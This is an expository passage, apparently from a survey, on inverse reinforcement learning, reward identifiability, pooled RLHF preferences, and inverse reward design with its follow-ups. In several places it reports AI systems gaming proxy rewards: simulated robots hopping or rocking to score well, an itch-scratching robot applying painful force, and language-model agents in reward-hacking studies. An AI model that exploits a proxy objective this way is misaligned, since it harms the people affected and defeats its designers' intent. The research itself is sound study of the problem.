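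Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that Rawat and Rust's figure of 16 to 24 percent is the relative increase in the share of trips on which the suggested route exactly matched the one the traveller took. This is narrower than a claim that the routes were better. For driving, the share of exact matches rose worldwide from 42.8 to 49.6 percent, a relative gain of 15.9 percent. For scooters and other two-wheelers, the relative gain was 24.1 percent.

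Learning a reward function had a large practical advantage over copying drivers directly. A copied policy has to specify what to do on every road for every destination, whereas a reward function needs only one set of numbers for the roads. An ordinary route-finding program can then use those numbers to plan a route between any two places, including pairs that nobody in the data travelled between. This works only if drivers choose routes that are good by their own standards.

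Allowing for noise also helped. In nine test cities, the engineers fitted the same simple reward function in several ways. Maximum-entropy IRL matched 45.2 percent of drives, compared with 42.7 percent for Google's hand-tuned system and 42.4 percent for a method that assumes drivers always take the best route. Richer reward functions raised the match rate to about 50 percent. The most accurate method, by a small margin, applied softmax to the next ten road segments and assumed the best route beyond them. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* suggests that people may compare every route nearby and only approximate the rest of the journey.

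Part of the gain came from correcting the map and had little to do with drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, Google's map data marked a road as private because of a gate that was almost never closed, and the old system sent drivers on a long detour. Drivers used the road anyway, so the new system gave that segment a large positive reward, which improved its directions. The match rate also measures prediction, and a system can predict behaviour well without learning what people want. The smart pantry, for example, predicted its owner's snacking very well. Navigation is a favourable case because most people are competent at getting home and have little reason to regret the road they took.

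Predicting behaviour under new conditions is a harder test of a model than predicting it under familiar ones. Rawat and Rust cite two field experiments in which economists fitted a model only to the control group and then accurately predicted how the treated group's behaviour would change. They add that such success depends on the model's identifying assumptions being at least roughly correct, and that these assumptions are hard to verify.

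### What stays ambiguous when the model is right

Suppose a person follows the softmax rule exactly, and the observer knows σ and has unlimited data. He still cannot pin down her reward function. Let him assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and replace r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

This change is called potential shaping. After discounting, the bonus for reaching a state cancels the penalty for leaving it one step later. Over a whole sequence of decisions, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which she cannot affect because it depends only on where she starts.

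For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and a woman is either at home or in town each day. Home has a potential of 0 and town has a potential of 10.

| Where she is and what she does | r | r′ |
|---|---|---|
| At home, stays there | 0 | 0 |
| At home, sets off for town | −1 | 8 |
| In town, stays there | 1 | 0 |
| In town, goes home | −1 | −11 |

Under r she enjoys being in town and mildly dislikes travelling. Under r′ being in town gives her no reward, but she loves setting off for it and hates going home. If she acts optimally from the next day on, then under either reward function setting off is worth 0.8 more than staying at home, and staying in town is worth 3.8 more than leaving. The observer therefore expects the same behaviour under both.

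Suppose a landslide blocks the road, so that she ends up back at home whenever she sets off. Under r she has no reason to try, since each attempt lowers her reward by 1. Under r′ she should set off every morning to collect her reward of 8. The two reward functions led to the same behaviour before the landslide only because setting off took her to town.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every compatible reward function leads to the same result in the intended use, such as planning routes in an unchanged town. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the exact extent of the ambiguity. For Boltzmann and maximum-entropy policies, it consists of potential shaping and changes that move reward between an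 action's possible outcomes without changing its average reward. This ambiguity is far smaller than in Armstrong and Mindermann's result, where every reward function is compatible with the behaviour.

One of the remaining candidates sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, which Rawat and Rust note an observer can always do. With σ = 1, this is the true reward shaped with Φ = V, and it fits the person's behaviour perfectly. But it closely resembles R_π, the degenerate reward for doing whatever one did.

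Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state. For example, researchers studying people who read fiction in instalments set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. If the fixed value is wrong, the model still fits the old data perfectly but may mispredict what people do under new conditions.

### What the diner's choices imply

With σ = 1, the softmax rule converts the diner's choices over 20 evenings directly into utilities. She had dessert on 7 of the 10 evenings with the trolley, so dessert was worth log(7/3) = +0.85 more to her than going without. She had it on 2 of the 10 evenings when she ordered in advance, which gives log(2/8) = −1.39. An observer who assigns dessert a single utility will pool the evenings, calculate log(9/11) = −0.20 from her 9 desserts in 20 evenings, and conclude that she slightly prefers to go without.

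That conclusion depends on how often the waiter brings the trolley. If he had brought it on 15 of the 20 evenings, the same habits would have led her to take dessert 57.5 percent of the time, and the pooled estimate would have been +0.30. The estimate becomes positive once the trolley comes on more than 60 percent of evenings.

Adjusting the amount of noise doesn't help. Under the softmax rule, a person takes the better of two options more than half the time, however large σ is. The diner should therefore take dessert on most evenings in both settings if it is better for her, and in neither if it is worse. Her behaviour contradicts a single fixed utility, which at least shows that the model is testable, a point in its favour.

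The observer can predict both rates correctly by giving dessert one utility when the trolley is there and another when it is not. But each utility is measured only relative to having no dessert in the same setting. Adding 100 to the utility of both options whenever the trolley appears would change none of her choices, so the observer still can't tell from them whether the restaurant should bring the trolley.

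### One utility for many people

Chatbot developers pool comparisons from many people, and the standard reward model assumes they all share one utility function. Suppose two users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, and a third prefers B by 3. The first two each choose A with probability 0.731 and the third with probability 0.047, so A wins 50.3 percent of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore puts A ahead by log(0.503/0.497), or about +0.01. But the users' average utility is higher for B, since A's average advantage is (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −0.33.

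The fit goes wrong because choice probabilities flatten out as preferences get stronger. Raising the strength of a preference from 1 to 3 only increases the chance of acting on it from 73 to 95 percent. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that, when the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the standard fit recovers a weighted average of people's utilities. People whose choices vary more get more weight, so those with the firmest preferences count least. In one example, 70 percent of users prefer an option by 1 and the other 30 percent oppose it. The fit favours the option however strongly the 30 percent object, because the 70 percent alone produce a majority of choices for it (0.7 × 0.731, or about 51 percent).

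Average utility may not be the right target. In these models a preference of 3 means only that someone picks B about 95 times in 100, and a person can be very consistent about something that hardly matters to her. Treating her 3 as three times as important as another user's 1 assumes that the noise in people's choices sets the same scale for everyone. Aouad and colleagues defend the average using the economist John Harsanyi's theorem about social welfare, but behaviour alone does not provide a common scale.

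Even if one accepts the average as the standard, anonymous comparisons do not reveal it. Three identical users who each preferred A by 0.01 would also choose it 50.3 percent of the time, and for them A really would be better on average. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that with at least two options and two types of user, no amount of anonymous data is enough to learn which option has the higher average utility.

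The standard method instead learns to rank answers by Borda count, which is how often an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developers happened to include, much as the diner's pooled utility depended on the waiter. In an example with three answers, raising one answer's share of the data from 2 to 4 percent changes which of the other two ranks higher.

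Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents liked each answer, then calculated the rankings that different mixes of alternatives would produce. Changing the mix could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. On a question about buying an electric car, the top answer under an equal mix was no group's favourite. These results are calculated from fitted utilities, so they show how easily the ranking could change, not how often the effect has misled developers.

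Knowing something about who made each comparison helps. If the same person judges two pairs, developers can estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct for it. If every type of user judges every pair, developers can recover the average exactly in the long run, but the method that Shirali and colleagues propose uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the chatbot directly on such data must discard the pairs on which types disagree to recover the average. Developers can keep all the data by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this takes more resources.

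Aouad and colleagues propose a method that needs no information about who answered. Their sign estimator finds the scores that put the winner ahead in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the margin. It recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around that average. Under symmetry, anyone who likes an option more than average has a counterpart who likes it less than average by the same amount, so the majority always prefers the option with the higher average utility. The three users above don't meet this condition, because two lie 1.33 above the average and one lies 2.67 below it. The sign estimator would choose A, as the standard fit does.

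The condition may matter less in practice than that example suggests. Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each a language model working from a real person's answers to about 500 questions. The simulated people compared pairs of chatbot answers, and their preferences were not exactly symmetric. The standard fit disagreed with their average utility on about 12 percent of pairs, compared with 8 percent for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also reduced the angle between the estimated and true directions of average preference from 63 to 41 degrees, which is still a large error. Finding the best scores exactly is computationally hard, so the test used a smooth approximation.

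### Reward models beyond Bradley–Terry

Other objections concern the use of a single score even for one person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality stands out in each comparison. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. One response is to drop scores and treat training as a game between two chatbots, where the winner is the one whose answer people would prefer. The paper also cites a proof that when preferences differ between people, developers need rankings of three or more answers, not just pairs, to identify the mix of preferences.

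*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the quality of each answer as uncertain rather than as a fixed score. The Bradley–Terry model is then a special case, under particular assumptions about how quality is distributed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses written feedback. A comparison alone records which answer won but not why, so a reward model may reward a superficial feature that tends to accompany good answers.

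The older model is still in use. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) starts from a reward model trained in the standard way, which had learned to rely on surface cues because they predicted people's choices in the training data. The remedy it tests keeps the Bradley–Terry formula. It estimates how each training comparison contributes to the reliance on these cues, reweights the comparisons, and retrains the reward model.

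## Inverse reward design: treating a stated objective as evidence

Engineers usually write a reward function for a robot, which then maximises it as though it were exactly what they wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the reward function as evidence of what they wanted. Writing a reward function is itself a behaviour, so interpreting it requires a behavioural model. The paper uses Boltzmann rationality, assuming that a designer is more likely to write an objective if it leads to good results in the situations she has in mind.

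"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that has to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She writes a proxy reward, a written stand-in for the objective she has in mind, that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot behaves well in every test. Later it encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and drives straight in because the proxy doesn't penalise lava.

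Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the remedy with how people understand ordinary speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The robot should likewise consider what else Alice could have written. A proxy with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in all her tests, so she had no reason to choose it over the one she wrote, and the robot can't infer her view of lava from the missing penalty.

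### The designer's problem and its inverse

Inverse reward design starts from the reward design problem, which Satinder Singh and colleagues defined earlier. That problem has four parts: the true reward function, a training environment M (a Markov decision process without rewards), a set of proxy reward functions the designer could write, and a model of how the robot will behave in M under each proxy. The designer looks for a proxy that makes the robot do well by the true reward. Singh's group was interested in robots with limited abilities, which may do better with a proxy that differs from the true reward. In inverse reward design, the designer's abilities are limited instead. The robot has to infer the true reward from the proxy she wrote, the environment she wrote it for and the alternatives she had.

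Suppose every reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells on a route. Let w be the true weights and v the weights in the proxy. Let φ(v) be the average feature counts when the robot follows v in training. The behavioural model is

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ(v)),

where w·φ(v) is the true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. A designer with β = 0 writes proxies at random, and one with a very large β almost always writes one of the best. The numbers in v matter only through the behaviour they lead to. Bayes' rule then gives

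P(w | v, M) ∝ [exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)] × P(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ(u)) du,

where the integral runs over every proxy u she could have written.

Z(w) measures how well the alternatives would have done if w were the true reward. Without it, the robot would favour reward functions that assign high reward to everything, since Alice's proxy does well under those too. Z(w) is very hard to compute because the integral may cover infinitely many values of u, and each requires solving a planning problem to find φ(u). Z(w) also depends on w, so it doesn't cancel.

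Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One draws a limited sample of proxies and sums over those, and they found it helped to add the behaviour that would be best under w itself. The other integrates over routes ξ with feature counts f(ξ) instead of over proxies:

Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w·f(ξ)) dξ)^β.

This turns the problem into maximum-entropy IRL. The robot works out what it would do in training under Alice's proxy, treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and infers her reward from those demonstrations.

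### The lava case by hand

A small example shows how much the robot can learn this way. Suppose that β is 1 and that two routes lead to the target in training, one over four cells of dirt and one over two cells of grass. The robot knows that each dirt cell is worth −1 to Alice. It gives equal probability to grass weights of −1 and −3 and, independently, to lava weights of −10, −1 and +8. Half the proxies Alice could write would send the robot along the dirt and half across the grass. She writes one that sends it along the dirt.

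If grass is worth −3, the dirt route scores −4 and the grass route −6, so the chance that she writes a dirt proxy is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.88. If grass is worth −1, the grass route scores −2 and the chance is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻²) = 0.12. The robot therefore raises its probability that Alice strongly dislikes grass from 50 to 88 percent.

Neither route contains any lava, so the lava weight enters every exponent multiplied by zero. It has no effect on the likelihood, and

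P(lava weight | proxy) = P(lava weight).

Each of the three values keeps its probability of one third, regardless of Alice's skill as a designer or the number she wrote next to "lava". This result depends on the prior treating the two weights as independent. If people who dislike grass also tend to dislike lava, evidence about her grass weight would also be evidence about her lava weight.

Suppose the robot now faces a direct route that crosses one cell of dirt and one of lava, and a detour that crosses four cells of dirt. The average lava weight is −1, so the direct route has an expected reward of −2, against −4 for the detour. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore drives into the lava. Planning for the expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, so it discards the uncertainty the inference was meant to preserve. A robot that plans for the worst case takes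 the detour, because the direct route's reward could be as low as −11, while the detour's is −4.

The caution about lava thus comes from the prior and the planning rule. If the prior had included only −1 and +8, even the worst-case planner would have taken the direct route. If the unfamiliar object were a pot of gold instead of lava, the same three weights would lead to the same detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, using the same example, and expect the robot will need to ask the designer questions.

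The inference contributes more when features that always occurred together in training later occur separately. Suppose the robot has two terrain sensors that always agree in training. Let a and b be the rewards for a reading of "target" on the first and second sensor. Only the sum a + b affects what the robot does in training. If the sum is 10, then (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10) explain Alice's proxy equally well. Later the robot meets lava, which the second sensor classifies as target and the first as grass. Leaving the grass reading aside, that cell is worth b, which could be 0, 5 or 10, while a real target is worth 10 under every split. A worst-case planner therefore goes to the real target. A simple rule against unfamiliar readings could miss this danger, because each sensor gave its reading many times in training.

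### Planning when the reward is uncertain

The robot can apply the worst case to a whole route or to each cell separately. For a whole route it looks for the ξ that maximises

min over w of w·f(ξ),

where w ranges over a sample of weights from the posterior. Cell by cell, it maximises the sum of the lowest reward for each cell, and the weights that give this lowest reward can differ from one cell to the next. This is more pessimistic, but it did substantially better in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that the finite sample is responsible. The whole-route version needs a single set of sampled weights that is bad news about every dangerous terrain at once.

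Worst-case plans also depend on which option is scored as zero. Suppose the restaurateur thinks that bringing the dessert trolley would make the diner either better off by 3 or worse off by 1, compared with leaving it in the kitchen. If he scores leaving it as zero, bringing it has a worst case of −1, so he leaves it. If he scores bringing it as zero, leaving it has a worst case of −3, so he brings it. A worst-case planner keeps to the zero option unless some alternative is better under every reward function he considers possible. Someone who maximises expected reward makes the same choice whichever option is scored as zero.

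The robot's builders therefore have to choose a reference. If they use the robot's initial state, it tends to stay where it is when very unsure. If they use the average feature counts from training, it tends to repeat what it did in training. They can also score each route by its log-probability under the maximum-entropy model, which compares it with the other available routes. The training counts worked best in the preliminary tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps and usually had similar routes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

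*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) lets a human demonstrator serve as the reference. It replaces the single worst case with the average over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent, and applies this average to the difference between the robot's reward and the demonstrator's. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), explains that such a robot imitates the demonstrator where it is unsure what matters, but can seek or avoid a state more consistently than the demonstrator did when the posterior strongly indicates that the state is good or bad.

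Chatbot developers face a similar choice when they train several reward models and the models disagree about an answer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common rules are special cases or approximations of

−k log E[exp(−r/k)],

where r is the uncertain reward and a smaller k means more caution. As k grows the formula approaches the average, and as k shrinks to zero it approaches the worst case. In the lava example, the direct route is worth −11, −2 or +7. With k = 20 it scores −3.3, which beats the detour's −4, and with k = 5 it scores −6.4, which does not. Developers often use the average minus a multiple of the variance, which is exact only when the uncertainty follows a bell curve. With k = 2 this shortcut gives the direct route −15.5, although none of the three possibilities is worse than −11. All of these rules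 need a believable measure of uncertainty, and Hahami and colleagues note that a standard Bradley–Terry reward model provides none. Training several models helps less if they all make the same mistakes.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world, Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. They compared a robot that maximised the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning, and counted how many runs touched lava.

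There were four conditions. In the side-effect condition, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, and the experimenters drew the proxy at random. The reward-hacking condition used the two sensors described above. In the other two conditions, the robot had no terrain labels. It received 50 numbers for each cell, whose typical values and spread depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of these terrains. In the other, she trained a classifier to recognise them and used its output to assign the rewards. Both methods gave lava an essentially arbitrary reward.

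The robots that used inverse reward design avoided side effects and deceptive cells better than the literal robot did (the paper plots the rates without stating them). They also avoided lava when they had only the raw numbers and no concept of lava, because reward functions that penalised such cells fitted the designer's proxy as well as any others. The classifier version was much harder for every robot because each map had several lava cells, and the classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one of them a target.

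These results are encouraging about avoiding lava, but the measure favours caution. A robot that never moved would have had a perfect score, and no test map contained anything unexpectedly good. The experiments also used simulated designers, so they don't show whether real people write proxies the way the model assumes.

### What the method assumes about designers

The central assumption is that the proxy works well in training. How engineers behave provides some evidence for this. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had arrived at their reward functions. In all eight publications whose authors described the process, they had adjusted the function by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. Engineers who work this way stop when the behaviour they observe looks right, which is roughly what the model assumes.

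The assumption fails if nobody looks closely or if the tests are too easy to pass. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined simulated humanoid robots that had learned to walk and crawl. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and both human raters, who were among the paper's authors, found all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies earned about as much by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Inverse reward design would make matters worse, because the robot would treat the hopping as showing what the benchmark's designers wanted. The designers may not have cared how a robot walked, but they almost certainly cared whether one injured patients.

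The robot also has to know which situations the designer considered. If Alice had thought about lava and decided it was harmless to this robot, treating her lava weight as meaningless would ignore a deliberate instruction. The true reward also has to be among the candidates. If a robot sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three matches what Alice wants.

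Finally, the model treats her errors as random and assumes that an error's probability depends only on how bad its consequences are, with worse errors being less likely. An engineer who habitually underrates rare accidents violates this assumption, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic biases to later work. The assumption is the near-rationality of the previous section, applied to the person's instructions instead of her choices. It is more plausible for an engineer testing a robot at her desk than for a diner looking at a dessert trolley, though how much more depends on how carefully she tests.

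### Asking the designer for more

Trial and error produces a lot of information that the final proxy leaves out. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that books flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first penalises only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, the program picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights because flight times had not yet caused a wrong choice, and the program later buys her a cheap overnight ticket.

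Their method selects a few reward functions and asks her to choose between them. Here it offers two that ignore layovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She would not buy either if the $7 flight were available, but her preference for the $8 flight shows that she minds flying overnight. Asking for the best of n possible proxies has at most n possible answers, whereas comparing them in pairs can reveal a complete ranking, and there are n! possible rankings. For five proxies, that is 5 answers compared with 120 rankings. Small queries also make Z(w) easy to compute, since it becomes a sum over the few options offered.

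The program chooses the query with the highest expected information gain,

H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)],

where H is entropy. The first term favours questions whose answer is hard to predict. Subtracting the second excludes questions that are unpredictable only because Alice herself would be choosing almost at random.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flight bookings and on a grid world with 20 hot or cold objects. After as few as five small queries, the program had lower regret in new environments than with ordinary inverse reward design, even when the queries were chosen at random. Actively chosen queries reduced regret further. Using queries about simple weighted sums of features, the program could also learn a true reward in which features interact. When it wrongly assumed that features did not interact, it became confident but still performed badly. All the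 answers came from simulated users who followed the program's assumed model exactly, including its value of β, so the results are probably optimistic.

These questions can't reveal what Alice thinks of lava if the training map has none, because no reward function on offer will make the robot touch it. She needs to see new environments, which the robot proposes in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021). It searches a large collection of simulated traffic scenes for those where her answer would be most informative. These tend to be scenes where the current reward fails, and she revises the reward before the car goes on the road. In tests with simulated designers and with robotics experts, this uncovered harder scenes and improved driving in unfamiliar ones more quickly. The method works only if the collection contains the kinds of scene that will cause trouble.

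In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) collects environments that the robot meets while working and asks the designer questions about each batch. This lets the inference include new features. The robot encounters these features before the designer has told it their value, so it plans cautiously, either for the worst case or with a penalty for variance. This caution has to last only until the next round of questions, when the robot may learn that it should have picked up something it avoided, such as a pot of gold.

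Another approach makes the designer's job easier. Finding one reward function that works in every training environment is frustrating, because a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate proxy for each environment and combine them by multiplying the likelihoods:

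P(w | v₁, …, vₙ) ∝ P(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(vₙ | w, Mₙ) × P(w).

They tested it with people, 30 in a grid world and 60 with a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Across the two studies, participants found writing separate rewards much easier than writing a joint one and did it in 51.4 percent less time. The resulting plans had 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. The robot planned for expected reward, so the lower regret did not come from caution. In the grid world, treating people's joint reward as evidence instead of following it literally also lowered regret, though separate rewards still did better. These results support inverse reward design better than Lavaland does, because people wrote the proxies.

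The advantage of separate rewards depends on how the problem is divided. With five kinds of terrain, separate rewards did best when each environment contained three or four of them. When every environment contained all five, the two methods performed about the same, since each separate reward was as hard to write as the joint one. With only two kinds per environment, the task was easy either way. The time saved was significant with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. In all the studies, Ratner and colleagues showed participants the route the robot should take, whereas real designers have to decide that for themselves and may be unsure.

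### Language models as designers and as readers

Direct uses of inverse reward design with language models still seem rare in late 2026, but language models now do part of the designer's job. A person describes a task, the model writes several reward functions as code, and a robot trains on each. *RDA* (2026) restates the reward design problem for this setting. It replaces the true reward with an instruction in text or video and adds a score for how well the robot's behaviour matches the instruction.

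*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of such a system, called Eureka, on a task where a robot arm presses a button. The model wrote eight reward functions. The best led to success in 89 percent of attempts and the worst in none, and Eureka kept the best one for revision. Some related systems let people choose which one to keep. In Mindermann and colleagues' terms, each person's choice answers a query with several options, so it could also be used to update a probability distribution over what that person wants. The instruction is also a proxy, written with only some situations in mind.

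A language model might also supply the knowledge that Lavaland's robots lacked. Human writing makes it fairly clear that robots should avoid lava and that people like gold, so a prior drawn from it could treat the two differently. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of simple grid worlds without explaining the goal or the symbols. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, correctly guessed that tiles marked L were lava. It still did badly when the lava moved, at least partly because it lost track of its own position. In a boat-racing task, telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its average score on the designer's hidden objective from −9 to 22. A version of the same model that reasons at length before acting reached 48 without any instruction. Stating the objective helped a good deal, but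 so did the ability to infer from the surroundings what the designer was likely to want.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also applies similar inference to the language model itself. It infers a distribution over the objectives that the model's behaviour implicitly optimises, whereas inverse reward design infers the designer's objective.

There may be a limit to how much any fixed instruction can achieve. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a proxy which the designer fixed in advance. They prove that, for the result to be safe, the proxy must carry at least

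(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and D grows as outcomes of misdirected optimisation become worse. If p is one in a million, the designer has to supply a million times D. The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome says nothing about the value of others. A second theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, but the number of bits can remain enormous.

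Reinterpreting Alice's proxy doesn't avoid this bound, because the robot cannot extract more information about her wishes than she put into it. If the robot maximises the average reward under its posterior, it is still maximising a function of what she wrote. It can avoid the bound by optimising less hard, as a cautious planner does, or by getting more information. Marklund and colleagues recommend studying agents that keep updating their objective while they work, by asking the designer about outcomes they are unsure of and learning from her reactions to their actions.

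## The case for modelling people's biases, or learning them

Inverse reward design treats a designer's errors as random, as Boltzmann rationality does for choices in general. But many errors are systematic. If a woman smokes every day and wishes she could quit, an observer who assumes random errors will predict her smoking well but conclude that she values smoking above quitting. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) use such a smoker to argue that the observer should build systematic errors into the behavioural model and infer them together with the preferences.

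### Temptation and false beliefs

Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, they switch to the $100. A constant discount factor cannot produce this reversal, because each day's wait shrinks a sum by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting can produce it by dividing the value of a sum d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, tomorrow's $110 is worth $55 today, less than the immediate $100. Seen from a month away, the larger sum is worth 110/32 = $3.44 and the smaller one 100/31 = $3.23.

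Evans and colleagues combine this with planning. The value of taking action a in state s, viewed from d steps earlier, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where U is the undiscounted utility, s′ is the next state and a′ is what the person expects to do there. She acts by applying the softmax rule to these values with d = 0. A naive person expects her later self to weigh things as she does now, so she works out a′ with a delay of d + 1. A sophisticated person knows that her later self will treat that moment as the present, and works out a′ with a delay of zero.

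Their example is a walk through a small town with a vegetarian café and two doughnut shops. Suppose that k = 1, that a doughnut brings 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, and that the café brings 4 at each of those times. The short route to the café takes five steps and passes a doughnut shop after three. At the start, the café is worth 4/6 + 4/7 = 1.24 and the doughnut 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.5, so a naive walker sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 10 − 10/2 = 5 and the café 4/3 + 4/4 = 2.33, so she goes in. A sophisticated walker foresees this and takes a seven-step detour to the café, which at the start is worth 4/8 + 4/9 = 0.94 to her, still more than the doughnut's 0.5.

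Evans and colleagues wrote a program that is given only the walker's route and uses Bayes' rule to infer her utilities, beliefs, impatience, amount of noise and type all at once. The naive walker ended up at the farther of the two doughnut shops, which makes no sense for someone who wanted a doughnut from the start. The program inferred that either her choices were very noisy or she was naive. If she was naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, because she headed for it, but not much more, because she stopped on the way. False beliefs can also explain a detour. If it leads past a closed noodle shop, the walker may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

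They then asked people to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café rated explanations about yielding to temptation or avoiding it highest. In another, people who had not seen this evidence wrote their own explanations, and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program ranked the same three explanations highest. In a third experiment, 50 people watched a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once, and 54 percent thought she preferred the café. The program gave that conclusion a probability of 59 percent, while a version without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

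The match between 54 and 59 is weaker evidence than it looks. The 54 has a margin of error of 7 points, so people may have been evenly split, and the share of people who give an answer is not the same thing as the probability each of them assigns to it. Still, about half of them did not assume that the walker most valued what she chose most often. Nobody knows whether they were right, because the walker is imaginary. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a standard other than human judgement.

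*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also applies the approach to language models, which play games over several rounds. Even if a player's preferences stay fixed, the value of a move can change depending on how the player plans and what it expects of its partner.

### Two biases that fit the diner

No single fixed utility explains why the diner took dessert on 7 of 10 evenings with the trolley but on 2 of 10 when she ordered in advance. A bias can explain the difference, but so can a different bias that implies the opposite about what she wants.

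Suppose first that she has a present bias of 0.5, meaning that anything later counts half as much as it would now. Dessert brings a benefit b when she eats it and a cost c afterwards, such as a bad night's sleep. With the trolley beside her, the benefit is immediate and the cost is not. When she orders in advance, both lie in the future. With σ = 1, the softmax rule gives

b − 0.5c = log(7/3) = 0.85 with the trolley,

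0.5(b − c) = log(2/8) = −1.39 in advance.

The second equation gives b − c = −2.77. Subtracting this from the first gives 0.5c = 3.62, so c = 7.24 and b = 4.47. Dessert leaves her worse off by 2.77, so the restaurant should keep the dessert trolley away from her.

Now suppose that she has no present bias but finds it embarrassing to ask for dessert before she has eaten anything. Let n be the net benefit of dessert and e the cost of the embarrassment, which she avoids when the trolley comes to her. Then

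n = log(7/3) = 0.85 with the trolley,

n − e = log(2/8) = −1.39 in advance,

so e = 2.23. Dessert is good for her, and the restaurant should bring the trolley every evening.

Each model has two fitted numbers and reproduces both rates exactly, so seeing more evenings of the same kind would not change the observer's prior odds between the models.

Getting the size of the bias right matters less here than getting its kind right. If later things count for a fraction m of their value instead of half, the equation for ordering in advance becomes m(b − c) = −1.39, so dessert is bad for her whatever m is. If the bias is embarrassment, the conclusion depends on which act the observer assumes is embarrassing. If she finds it awkward to refuse the trolley but not to order early, the same 2.23 measures the awkwardness of refusing. The net benefit of dessert is then −1.39, and she is again better off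 without it.

### Learning the bias from data

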